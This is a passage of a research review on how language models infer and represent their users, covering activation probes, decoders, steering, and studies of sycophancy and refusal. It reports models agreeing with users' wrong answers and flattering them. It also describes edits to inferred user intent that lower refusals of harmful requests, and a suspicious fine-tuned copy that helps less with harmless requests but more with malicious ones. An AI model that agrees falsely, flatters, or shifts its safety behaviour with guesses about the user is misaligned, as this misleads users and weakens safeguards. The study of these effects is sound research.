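A model may suggest children's films to a user who asks about playground games because it infers that the user is a child, or simply because the conversation is about playgrounds. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. Evidence from more natural conversations favours the second. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), models often give different demographic groups significantly different answers to high-stakes questions, but the differences are small and come mainly from what the conversation is about. The users' demographics were hard to recover from the conversation,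 whether by direct questions or linear probes.

This is consistent with the near-perfect scores on synthetic dialogues, because those users said who they were or mentioned something that strongly implied it. People asking for help with a spreadsheet usually don't do either.

### Questioning the activations in plain language

Unlike a linear probe, which can read only the attribute it was built for, the decoder that Choi and colleagues built at Transluce is itself a language model, so it can answer questions about any attribute.

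The training data starts with 80 kinds of attribute, from religion to how often someone exercises. For each value of an attribute, another language model wrote a system prompt that revealed the value and a question that a good assistant would answer differently because of it. For example, the system prompt might say that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might then ask how many calories to eat. The researchers kept an example only if the model's answer showed a belief about the user that matched the intended value. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 79,000 of 399,000 candidates passed. The rest failed because the answer didn't reflect clearly enough what the model had been told about the user, or because the example was bad.

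Next, they ran each surviving example through the model and saved only the activations for the user's question. The decoder never received the system prompt's activations, so it couldn't copy the sentence that revealed the attribute. Anything it learned about the user's exercise had to come from the activations for a question about calories.

The decoder started as a copy of the model under study. Its input was a row of question marks followed by a question in ordinary English, such as what the model believes about the user's nationality. The researchers replaced the question marks' activations with the saved ones, a procedure called activation patching, and trained the decoder to answer correctly. They left six attributes, including gender, out of the training to test whether the decoder could answer questions about attributes it hadn't seen.

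The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants also filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder for Llama-3.1-8B identified the user's gender correctly in 61% of conversations, against 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. Neither figure is impressive for an attribute with two common values. But the decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, and it predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders. So in some of the cases where the decoder was wrong about the user, it had presumably read the model's belief correctly and the model was wrong.

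Revealed belief can also vary with the task used to elicit it. The researchers asked the model to write a Wikipedia summary box and an obituary for the user, and kept the conversations where the two agreed on gender. They had to choose these tasks carefully because when they asked for a third-person story about the user, the model almost always made the main character female, whoever the user was.

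With Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder got 47% of the PRISM users' genders right. Asking the model directly got 26% right with an open question and 6% with multiple choice, both much worse than for the smaller model. The larger model may have declined to guess more often because gender is a sensitive topic. These results suggest that asking becomes less reliable as models improve, but they come from only one family of models.

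We can't learn how a model infers who its user is just by reading its written reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues tested how two Claude models respond to users the models recognise, the models' reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials.

Anthropic's researchers have developed a way to read a model's activations without choosing attributes in advance, which they describe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's site for interpretability research. One language model turns the activations into a text description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that text. In models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned traits of the user such as gender. But training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, so each description still needs to be checked against the model's behaviour.

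### Good readers that make poor editors

Transluce's decoder can also propose edits to a model's activations. For example, to change the model's inference about a user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon, the researchers wrote ten questions whose answers should point to Lebanon. They then adjusted the saved activations in 20 small steps, each of which made the decoder more likely to give those answers. Finally, they put the adjusted activations back into the original model and looked at what it wrote.

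They built one decoder that read every layer of the model and another that read only layer 15, near the middle. The two read about equally well. Edits made with the every-layer decoder changed the model's behaviour for most pairs of values. Edits made with the single-layer decoder changed that decoder's own answers from Switzerland to Lebanon but changed the model's behaviour much less.

One likely reason is that an edit at layer 15 leaves the cue intact in earlier layers, where each new token of the reply can still draw on the unedited version of the user's message. The search for an edit can also go wrong because it accepts any change that makes the decoder answer "Lebanon", and some of those changes may exploit quirks of the decoder that are irrelevant to the original model. The number of layers is probably not the whole explanation, because a third decoder, which took a different set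 of numbers from every layer, also read well but steered poorly.

The circuit-edit test avoids this problem by using edits that the decoder did not help choose. The team traced which neurons pushed Llama-3.1-8B toward particular countries, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then increased the activity of the France neurons, for example, while the model processed a user's message about something else, such as a breakfast of Korean stew. The model became more likely to write "France" as the user's country, and the decoder's answer shifted accordingly, although its training had included no edits of this kind. The single-layer decoder tracked these edits as well as the other decoder did, so its reading was sound despite the flaws in the edits it proposed.

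### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues looked for a single small component that does both jobs well. Belief Self-Distillation, published in September 2026, compresses a model's beliefs about thirteen attributes of its user into a list of 128 numbers, chosen so that putting the list into another copy of the model recreates those beliefs.

The researchers first measure the model's beliefs about the user by showing it a conversation and asking multiple-choice questions. They vary the wording and rotate the options so that any bias toward the letter A cancels out. The answers give a set of probabilities b for each attribute, such as 60% low income, 30% middle and 10% high.

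They then run two frozen copies of the model. The teacher sees the conversation. The student sees only the question about the user, so on its own it can do no better than guess. A read map, A, compresses the teacher's activations h at one layer into the user vector v:

v = A h

In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers and v has 128. A write map, B, turns v back into 4,096 numbers and adds them to the student's activations at the same layer:

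student's new activations = student's activations + B v

The student now answers the question, which gives a second set of probabilities, b̂. Training adjusts A and B, and nothing else, to make b̂ match b. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over conversations and attributes:

loss = Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / b̂ᵢ)

Take the user whose probabilities for low, middle and high income are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the student, knowing nothing, gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The loss is

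0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.38

If the vector moves the student's prediction to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.02. The student has never seen the conversation, so the information that corrected its prediction must have come through the 128 numbers.

Very little is lost in the squeezing. Linear probes recovered the beliefs from the user vector almost as well as from the full activations, scoring 0.67 against 0.70 in Llama, where random vectors gave 0.32. (The score is F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. Its maximum is 1.)

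To make an edit, the researchers took the difference between the average vectors for two values, such as male and female, and added it through B. The flip rate is how often the model's answer to the multiple-choice question changed. They compared these edits with random edits of the same size and with edits that added a difference of averages taken directly from the raw activations.

| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random edit |
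|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector does best in all three models, and the result is clearly strongest in Llama. The write map, B, also contributes a good deal. With the same user vector, the learned map did better than a random one for 85 of 86 pairs of values in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

The comparison with raw activations is somewhat unfair, because A and B were trained to change the answers to these same questions, while the raw directions weren't trained at all. The researchers also give examples of edits carrying over to ordinary writing, where they change the protagonist of a story or a recommended film, but they don't go beyond examples. The 78% is therefore best read as a measure of how well the method controls what the model reports about the user, not how well it controls the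 way the model treats the user.

Editing one attribute also changes others. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, their measure of movement in the other twelve averaged 37%. An edit meant to raise the model's estimate of the user's wealth may therefore also raise its estimate of their education, or change its estimate of their politics. Some of this could be correct inference, because wealth and education are correlated and a model should use evidence about one when estimating the other.

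### Stated facts and natural conversation

Many earlier studies stated the user's attributes or planted stereotypical cues. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used controlled cues of this kind to study how stereotypes affect the demographics that models infer. Holmov and colleagues built a similar probe to test whether it would work on natural conversation. They put sentences like "I don't have much money" before unrelated requests and trained probes on the resulting activations.

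In Llama, probes trained on explicit statements scored 0.99 on more examples of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34. The drop was just as large in Qwen and OLMo. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred much better, scoring 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements.

Part of the drop may have come from scoring the two sets differently, since the correct answer was what the user had said in the explicit examples but what the model had inferred in the natural ones. But if the model stored "this user is poor" in one place, whether the user had said it or the model had inferred it, the probe should have done better than it did. The probe had probably learned to detect users stating such facts about themselves.

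That makes it hard to generalize from the high scores on stated attributes to real use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti leave open whether their results hold for organic conversations. Their probes did transfer from statements to names and jobs, but the new prompts were still short introductions in which the user mentioned little else.

### Inferred intent and refusal

In every model, four of the thirteen user attributes had nearly the same direction: from bad intentions to good, from sceptical of AI to trusting, from intolerant of its errors to tolerant, and from hostile to conversational. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

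Holmov and colleagues found that a user's position along this direction predicted whether Llama would refuse a request. Changing the position changed how often Llama refused harmful requests with the same wording. Changing the represented gender had much less effect, about the same as a random edit. Llama still refused many of the requests whatever it represented about the user's intent, so refusal depends on both the request and the inferred user.

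For developers, this means that the model's safety behaviour depends partly on an unstated judgement, and that safety measures should work even when that judgement is wrong. The researchers present the result as a vulnerability that needs fixing.

It is less certain that the direction represents the user's intent rather than the danger of the request. About 31,000 of the study's 58,000 conversations came from a collection of adversarial prompts, and the rest from ordinary chats. If most of the users whom the model judged malicious, sceptical or hostile came from the adversarial collection, each of the four steps would largely measure the difference between adversarial prompts and ordinary chats, which would explain why the steps are nearly parallel. Rebuilding the direction from ordinary, harmless requests by polite and hostile users, then testing whether it still affects refusals, would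 be a good check.

### A geometry shared across models

The three models come from different developers, but they represent users in similar ways. After subtracting each model's average user vector, the researchers compared the remaining patterns using CKA, a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.75, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

They also tried translating user vectors from one model to another. They found the rotation that best aligned the two models' average vectors for each attribute value, then applied it to individual user vectors. They tested this only on conversations where the two models disagreed about the user. After the transfer, the second model's probe recovered the first model's belief in 53–54% of cases, against 30% with a random rotation. This shows that the vectors are compatible, but they didn't test whether the second model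 would then behave as the first one does.

Similar training data could produce this agreement without the models having anything deeper in common. If educated users tend to write in similar ways, models trained on the web should place them near each other. The study also used the same conversations and thirteen questions for all three models, which would bring the models' vectors closer together.

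When the researchers decoded the average vector they had subtracted, all three models gave a male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral user with good intentions. The researchers call this the default user, though only the good intentions came with high confidence (0.98). But when Transluce asked a Llama-3.1 model for a story, its default user was female, and in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* a small Llama model overwhelmingly predicted that users were children, whatever their actual age. When a model has little information about a user, its apparent picture of them seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask.

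### One user state or a bundle of attributes

Belief Self-Distillation always produces one user vector, whatever is in the network, so the vector doesn't prove that a model has one unified state for its user. The thirteen attributes have 44 possible values between them. Because the probabilities for each attribute must add up to 1, 44 − 13 = 31 numbers are enough to specify all the probabilities separately. The vector has 128 numbers, so it could hold thirteen unconnected estimates with room to spare.

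Yan and colleagues tested more directly how attributes combine. They compared dialogues with two sorts of cue, such as race and gender, with dialogues that had only one. If the network simply adds its estimates together, the change in activations from both cues should equal the sum of the separate changes. They fitted

change from both ≈ α × change from the first + β × change from the second

and found average weights of 0.84 and 0.80 for race and gender in Llama, not far below the 1 and 1 of exact addition. Across all the models and pairs, this accounted for the combined change with a fit of 0.65 on average, where 1 would be perfect. Using only one of the two cues gave 0.44.

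That is roughly how a bundle should behave, but the fit fell to about 0.10 when the two single-cue changes came from a different dialogue in the same condition. Most of each change was specific to what that user had said, and only a small part was common to everyone with the same implied gender or race. The changes that add up may therefore mostly reflect the topics of the dialogues.

The cues' effects added up less well in the film recommendations than in the activations. Together, two cues changed the recommendations 28–38% less than the sum of their separate effects. This may reflect the task more than the user model, because a list of five films has limited space.

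A stricter test of whether a model represents user attributes separately is to remove one and leave the rest. Yan and colleagues did this in 18 settings, deleting the direction for one attribute while the model wrote. Films stereotypically associated with that attribute became significantly rarer in seven settings, and in three of those, films associated with the other attribute were unaffected. In Mistral, deleting the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 13 points but also lowered the share of age-associated films by 10.

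A model may also represent a single attribute with several directions rather than one. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* divides a user's persona into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each persona occupies a small region with several dimensions.

These results suggest that a model forms several overlapping estimates about its user rather than one unified representation. Some estimates can be changed alone, but changing many of them also changes others, and the model may represent the same fact differently depending on the kind of cue. The shared direction for intent, trust, tolerance and hostility is the best candidate for something more unified, provided it holds up when the data it came from is checked.

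It is also the closest any of these studies comes to describing a relationship, because it covers how the user relates to the assistant. But none of the thirteen attributes, and none of the questions Transluce asked its decoder, is about what the assistant owes the user.

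## Whether one picture of the user drives different behaviours

A chat model might tell one user that a wrong answer is right, call another's dull business plan brilliant, and refuse a third user's request that it would fulfil for a user who seemed more trustworthy. If all three behaviours depend on one representation of the user, or of the assistant's relationship to the user, changing that representation should change all three. The first two are forms of sycophancy, which researchers have studied in the most detail. The most direct argument against a common cause also comes from this research, which found that agreement and flattery have different directions in activation space.

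### How a user's opinion changes an answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions, first alone and then with a user's opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The opinion was always wrong, yet the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The rate was almost the same whether users described themselves as beginners or experts.

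Whose opinion it was mattered more. On average, models agreed with an opinion 13.6% more often when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed it to somebody else. We would expect this if the person in the user's role had a special influence on the assistant. But two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, are base models that nobody had trained to serve a user. Training on ordinary text may be enough to explain the effect, since a document in which someone writes "I believe the answer is B" is likely to go on to give B as the answer.

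Wang and colleagues also measured which answer Llama-3.1-8B favoured at each of its 32 layers. When the user gave no opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed from about layer 16. When the user gave one, that preference never became strong, and the model clearly favoured the user's answer by about layer 19. The opinion therefore seems to prevent the model from settling on the correct answer, rather than replacing that answer later.

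In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found out how a user's opinion reaches the model's answer. They chose questions that a model answered correctly when no opinion was given but got wrong after the user gave one. For comparison, they made a version with no opinion in which they swapped two answer labels, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. The letter the model chooses changes in both versions, but only one of them includes a user's opinion.

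They then copied the activations at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, from the original question into each altered version. They measured how far this restored the original answer:

recovery = (gap after copying − gap in altered version) / (gap in original − gap in altered version)

The gap is how strongly the model favours the original letter over the new one. If the gap is 4 in the original, −2 in the altered version and 1 after copying, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, or halfway back to the original.

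In Llama, recovery began at around layer 12 for the user's opinion and at layer 17, where the network retrieves its answer, for the swapped labels. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the network retrieves an answer, and it biases which answer is retrieved.

A small number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry the user's opinion forward. Switching off a few of them in Llama removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, more heads carried the signal. Mostly the same heads were involved when the questions were open-ended trivia, when the user objected in a second message, and when the user described an answer without naming it.

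"Are you sure?" doesn't suggest an answer, and a separate set of heads responded to it by suppressing the model's original answer. If the model agreed because it represented "this person wants me to give way", we might expect it to use the same heads for this question as for a stated opinion. The heads that carry a stated opinion seem to pass on what the user said, which doesn't require any judgement about the user.

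### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the true answer:

sycophantic agreement: y = c, but c ≠ y*

genuine agreement: y = c = y*

The third behaviour, sycophantic praise, is exaggerated flattery of the user, regardless of the answer. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a reply that calls them brilliant and agrees that the answer is 5 counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

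The test questions were simple sums and facts that the model answered correctly when nobody expressed a view. The researchers independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise, which they worded in many ways. They calculated each behaviour's direction as the difference between the average for replies that showed it and the average for those that didn't.

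In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer.

They then steered along each direction in turn. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the target behaviour and for the other behaviour that changed most.

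| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Each behaviour can therefore change with little effect on the others. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is several distinct behaviours, and that training a model to stop agreeing with users' errors may leave it just as likely to flatter them.

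The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger than the evidence that genuine and sycophantic agreement are separate from each other. Before steering, the main model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Steering toward sycophantic agreement therefore couldn't raise genuine agreement, and steering away from genuine agreement could barely lower sycophantic agreement. A single mechanism for agreeing could have produced the same results.

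A harder set of questions about popular misconceptions left more room for change. Without steering, 49.8% of the answers agreed with the user's misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. Steering toward sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. Steering toward genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as the others. In longer conversations where users kept pressing a false belief, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction, but the two had similar effects on how often the model changed its mind.

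The angle between the two agreement directions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a network stores just two numbers. The first is +1 if the model agrees and −1 if it disagrees, and the second is +1 if the user's claim is true and −1 if it is false. With equal numbers of all four combinations, subtracting the averages gives

sycophantic agreement: (1, −1) − (−1/3, 1/3) = (4/3, −4/3)

genuine agreement: (1, 1) − (−1/3, −1/3) = (4/3, 4/3)

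These directions have a cosine similarity of 0, even though the network uses the same single number for agreement in both cases. If the early layers contained only that number, both directions would be (4/3, 0) and their similarity would be 1. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 is about what we would see if a single agreement signal came first and a judgement about whether the claim is true joined it later.

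### The same heads, different directions

Separate directions can come from the same parts of the network. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they behaved when a user's opinion was right and when it was wrong, then ranked them again using true and false statements with no user involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

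Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. These heads seem to carry a signal that the claim is wrong, which normally makes the model less likely to agree. By contrast, the heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues found pull the model toward the user's answer.

Pandey then looked at contested opinions, which have no correct answer. Agreeing with these opinions used many of the same heads as agreeing with factual errors, but the heads wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction. Switching them off had only small and inconsistent effects. Some overlap is also normal. In Gemma-2-2B, unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic shared heads at four to seven times the rate expected by chance, though tasks that involved judging correctness shared considerably more.

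Factual sycophancy therefore has a common component, but this component appears to track whether a statement is false and need not represent anything about the user. It also persists when the assistant's behaviour changes. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5% between versions 3.1 and 3.3 of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, which differ only in their post-training, yet the number of shared heads among the top 72 hardly changed, from 57 to 51.

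The answer may also depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) had users push back with phrases like "That's not correct" after the assistant had either corrected a false claim or declined to endorse an opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and they worked about equally well for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11, and steering with the opinion direction moved opinion sycophancy by 59 points, compared with only 19 for the factual direction.

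Gemma is the clearest case of a common direction. However, a classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies detected sycophancy almost as well as the probes did, scoring 0.97 against 0.98 for facts and 0.91 against 0.93 for opinions. The researchers took the activations from the end of each finished reply, and replies in which the model gives in tend to contain the same apologies, so the common direction may partly represent that wording.

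### What the model assumes the user wants

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, derived directions from models' assumptions about the user, whereas all the directions above come from claims or replies. They asked several models to rate users from 0 to 1 on nine scales, including whether the user wanted validation, emotional support or information, and whether the user was right. They then trained probes to predict these ratings from Llama's activations while it read the user's message, and steered along the probes' directions.

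They graded the replies for three kinds of social sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, being vague instead of direct, and accepting a questionable premise. Steering toward assumptions such as "wants emotional support" increased validation and vagueness. Steering toward "wants information" or "wants practical help" reduced validation and slightly reduced the acceptance of questionable premises. Contrary to one prediction, steering toward "wants objectivity" made the replies vaguer.

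This is better evidence for a shared user state than anything from the studies of agreement, because a single assumption about the user changed more than one behaviour. For a similar reduction in sycophancy, steering on that assumption lowered an automated measure of reply quality by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% for steering on sycophancy directly.

However, steering on the same assumptions had only weak and noisy effects on whether the model accepted a wrong answer to a trivia question. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't establish a unique internal state, and that the directions may capture features of language that go along with the assumptions. For example, a direction for "wants emotional support" might make any text warmer. Applying it to a letter between two fictional characters would help show whether it has anything to do with the user.

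The researchers suggest that the models' assumptions come from conversations between people. They showed participants messages that implicitly asked for reassurance. When the message was to another person, 94% said the sender wanted emotional support or reassurance, while 58% of those who imagined sending it to an AI expected that kind of reply. The models' assumptions were closer to the first group's answers. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which may account for some of the gap. If this explanation is right, the assistant is applying what it learned about how people treat each other, as the general machinery account predicts, and post-training hasn't given it a separate understanding of what people want from an AI.

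### Different help for different people

What a model infers about its user can also affect how much it helps, as Zhong and colleagues found with users whom leading models recognise. When Holmov and colleagues edited Llama's picture of a user's intent from bad to good, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. But users may get different answers because they raised different topics, so different answers don't by themselves show that a model is responding to who the user is.

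Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed what a model expects of its users in general and then measured several behaviours. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. Each copy read about people doing the same tasks, such as a researcher reviewing the literature, but the people's usual motive differed between copies. In one set of documents people mostly used AI to help others, in another to exploit others, in a third to pursue their own legitimate goals, and in a fourth simply to get a task done.

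The copy that had read about exploitative users saw bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, while the others did so in at most 2%. It also assisted less fully with harmless requests, scoring 0.79 compared with the original model's 0.87. Its preference for tasks that benefited the user over tasks that benefited someone else almost disappeared, falling from 1.57 to 0.15. It was also the least sycophantic of all the models.

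One change in what a model expects of people can therefore affect many kinds of conduct, as we would expect if those kinds of conduct shared a representation. But suspicion doesn't always make the assistant hold back. The suspicious copy gave *more* help with malicious requests than the original model did, scoring 0.27 against 0.03, and more still when the user's earlier requests had been exploitative. In Holmov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a worse view of the user was associated with more refusals.

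The sycophancy results are equally hard to reconcile with a fixed link between what a model assumes about users and how it treats them. The suspicious copy was more likely than the others to assume that users wanted validation, yet it validated them less. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, strengthening that assumption increased validation.

Two models can apparently hold the same belief about a user and treat that user in opposite ways, so something besides the user model must account for the difference. It could be a representation of the relationship, or the suspicious copy's whole character may have changed, since training also raised its scores on tests for traits such as manipulativeness. Kumar and colleagues found that limiting its drift away from the usual assistant character left its beliefs about users, and its choices in a game about trusting others with money, largely unchanged.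 It would be useful to know whether the help it gives would also stay largely unchanged.

### Separate outputs from one state

Agreement and praise could depend on a common representation even if each can change alone. A fire sensor can both ring a building's bells and unlock its doors, and cutting the wire to the bells doesn't stop the sensor from unlocking the doors. Similarly, a state such as "this person needs to hear something nice" could feed one mechanism for agreeing and another for praising.

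Vennemeyer and colleagues took their directions from replies that already contained the agreement or the praise, so the directions probably capture how the model produces each behaviour, after any shared picture of the user has had its effect. Their results count against a single mechanism that produces every kind of sycophancy, which is all they claim to rule out. The results are little evidence on whether separate mechanisms draw on one picture of the user.

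Still, we shouldn't assume by default that a shared state explains these behaviours when nobody has found one. For agreement about facts, the evidence is mostly against a shared state, since models use different attention heads to respond to a stated opinion and to "Are you sure?", and their assumptions about the user have little effect. For tone and reassurance, Cheng and colleagues have found a plausible candidate. Praise is the obvious behaviour to test next, because nobody has shown whether the assumptions that increase validation also increase flattery.

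An experiment could tell the two explanations apart by editing the candidate state while the model reads the user's message. Suppose that adding a remark about having had a terrible week raises the model's agreement with the same wrong claim from 20% to 40%, and its praise for the same weak essay from 10% to 30%. The researcher would leave the remark in the text and undo its effect in one place in the model at a time.

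| What the researcher resets to its value without the remark | If one state drives both | If each has its own cause |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate state, before the reply | Agreement 20%, praise 10% | Only one of them falls |
| The agreement direction, during the reply | Agreement 20%, praise 30% | Agreement 20%, praise 30% |

Only the first row distinguishes the two explanations. Both predict the same result in the second row, which is close to what Vennemeyer and colleagues did. The researcher would need to repeat the first row's test with other cues, such as a user who asks for blunt criticism, and with other behaviours, such as whether the assistant points out a serious flaw the user hasn't asked about. The earlier comparisons with fictional characters and unattended tasks would still be necessary.

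A success in the first row could still reflect a belief about the user and not a representation of what the assistant owes them. A researcher could check this with Kumar and colleagues' models by making the same edit in the original model and the suspicious copy, after confirming that it changes the same belief in both. If the belief "this person needs reassurance" makes one model's replies kinder and the other's colder, the edit has changed the model's belief about the user, and the assistant's stance toward that user is represented elsewhere in the network.

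## Whether models treat human and AI partners differently

If a model has learned a relationship template specific to humans, it should behave differently when its partner is a machine. Models do behave differently when told that their partner is an AI, but whether they treat the human or the AI better varies by task.

### Talking to Gregory or to ChatGPT

Metzgar's slides, *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, present unfinished work at Princeton University on one old model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, from 2023. Metzgar used the model to simulate 50 participants, each of whom discussed 40 topics with a partner, for a total of 2,000 five-turn conversations. The partner was always a language model too, but the participant's prompt stated that it believed it was speaking to a human, such as Gregory, or to an AI, such as ChatGPT.

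In another 2,000 conversations, the prompt used the same words, "a human" or "an AI", but only as a meaningless code word for the session, unrelated to the partner.

Metzgar compared 23 measures of language. With the partner labels, 17 of them differed between the two conditions, compared with none when code words were used as a control. Supposed humans got more questions, more phrases about mental states and more casual speech, including fillers such as "like", while supposed AIs got politer and more positive replies. Some measures are totals of others on the list, so 17 overstates the number of separate changes, but the contrast with zero is striking. The code words came without names, so some of the differences may be a response to "Gregory" and "ChatGPT" in particular.

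The model doesn't seem to have copied what people do in this situation. In a parallel study, Metzgar had 23 people talk in a brain scanner to partners labelled as human or AI, though all were the same AI system. By Metzgar's count, only four of the 23 measures differed. On social topics, people asked the supposed AI more questions, whereas the model asked the supposed humans more.

### Reading and editing the partner's identity

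Metzgar then trained a linear probe at each of 41 layers to predict which kind of partner the participant supposedly had from the activations just before it replied. The best probe was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the code words, the best probe reached 55%, and no layer was reliably above chance. The model therefore retains the partner's identity until it writes a reply, but not a code word it doesn't need.

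However, a simple baseline may also score high, as Garg found for the early probes of users' attributes. The conversations with supposed humans were chattier, so the probe may have detected style. The code-word control doesn't rule this out, because its conversations didn't differ in style. A classifier given only the words of each conversation would show how much of the 79.5% comes from style.

To test for an effect on behaviour, Metzgar had the model answer 60 questions while adding the probe's weights w to its activations h, in the 15 layers where the probes worked best:

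h′ = h + N y w

The value of y is +1 for "human" and −1 for "AI", and N sets the strength of the push. When N was 4, 13 of 21 language measures differed between the "human" and "AI" pushes, and 11 of those changed the same way as in the labelled conversations. Metzgar chose this strength from six partly because it changed many measures, so the count is somewhat inflated. It would also help to know how many measures change when the push is in a random direction.

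One of the questions was how to ask a neighbour to be quieter. When steered toward "human", the model filled its reply with stage directions such as *giggle* and *blush*, so the edit seems to have pushed it outside its normal range. The model wrote a numbered list of tips both when steered toward "AI" and when unedited. If it normally treated its user as a human, we would expect its unedited reply to look more like the "human" one. A single example can't settle this, but the steering direction may have more to do with casual and formal speech than with humans and AIs.

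In both versions, the model readily helped and recommended much the same considerate approach. None of the measures covers honesty or whether the advice is good for the person who asked, which is where a difference in what the assistant owes its partner would show up.

### Whether the direction is about minds

The model might talk differently to humans because it represents them as having feelings and intentions, or for a shallower reason. To find out, Metzgar chose ten aspects of mind and wrote 40 prompts about a human and 40 matched prompts about an AI for each. For attention, one prompt describes a human searching a cluttered desk for something, and a similar one describes an AI scanning a database for matching entries. The contrast between the activations for the two sets gives a concept vector, c. Metzgar measured how closely each concept vector lined up with the probe's weights, using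 the squared cosine similarity:

alignment = cos²(c, w)

Any contrast between humans and AIs might produce some alignment, so Metzgar added two controls. One compared human biology with a machine equivalent, for example cells that repair a wound with subroutines that repair a module. The other compared round shapes with angular ones. All ten aspects of mind, including emotions, intentions and attention, aligned with the probe more closely than either control did. Formality, expertise and helpfulness were each hard to distinguish from at least one control.

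This is evidence that the direction represents more than formality. But feelings and intentions come up in casual talk far more often than cell division does, so a direction for chattiness might produce the same result. Squaring the similarity discards its sign, so a concept vector pointing the opposite way would count as aligned. Alignment also doesn't show that the model uses the concept when it replies. Metzgar has begun steering along the concept vectors themselves, and so far describes their effect on behaviour as a "maybe".

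The helpfulness result matters most to the question of whether models learn a relationship template. The helpfulness prompts contrasted simply fulfilling a request with having a genuine dialogue, and they aligned with the probe no better than the prompts about shapes did. The probe's direction may therefore represent what kind of being the partner is, but not what the assistant is there to do for it.

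### Requests from AI agents

Refusals measure how an assistant treats its partner more directly than politeness or fillers do. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how models respond to requests that would shift power. It compares responses to the same request from a human and from a user who claims to be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own.

Models refused requests from AI agents more often than requests from humans. The odds of refusal were 2.01 to 2.24 times as high for three types of request that would shift power, and 1.43 times as high for a control type. For example, if a model refused 20% of requests of each type from humans, it would refuse about 35% of power-shifting requests from agents, based on the middle figure of 2.13, and about 26% of control requests.

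A strict template predicts a difference like this, because an assistant that owes something special to humans would owe less to a program. But the difference may reflect only a judgment about risk. It is reasonable to be more careful about giving power to an unsupervised program than to a person, and a model could reach that conclusion without representing a relationship to either. The larger effect for power-shifting requests fits this explanation well.

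The risk of shifting power doesn't explain the smaller effect in the control requests. A template could explain it, or the model might treat any user who opens by saying it is an AI as suspect, since few ordinary users do. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the AI agent with other unusual requesters, such as a company's automated booking system or a user who claims to be a visiting diplomat.

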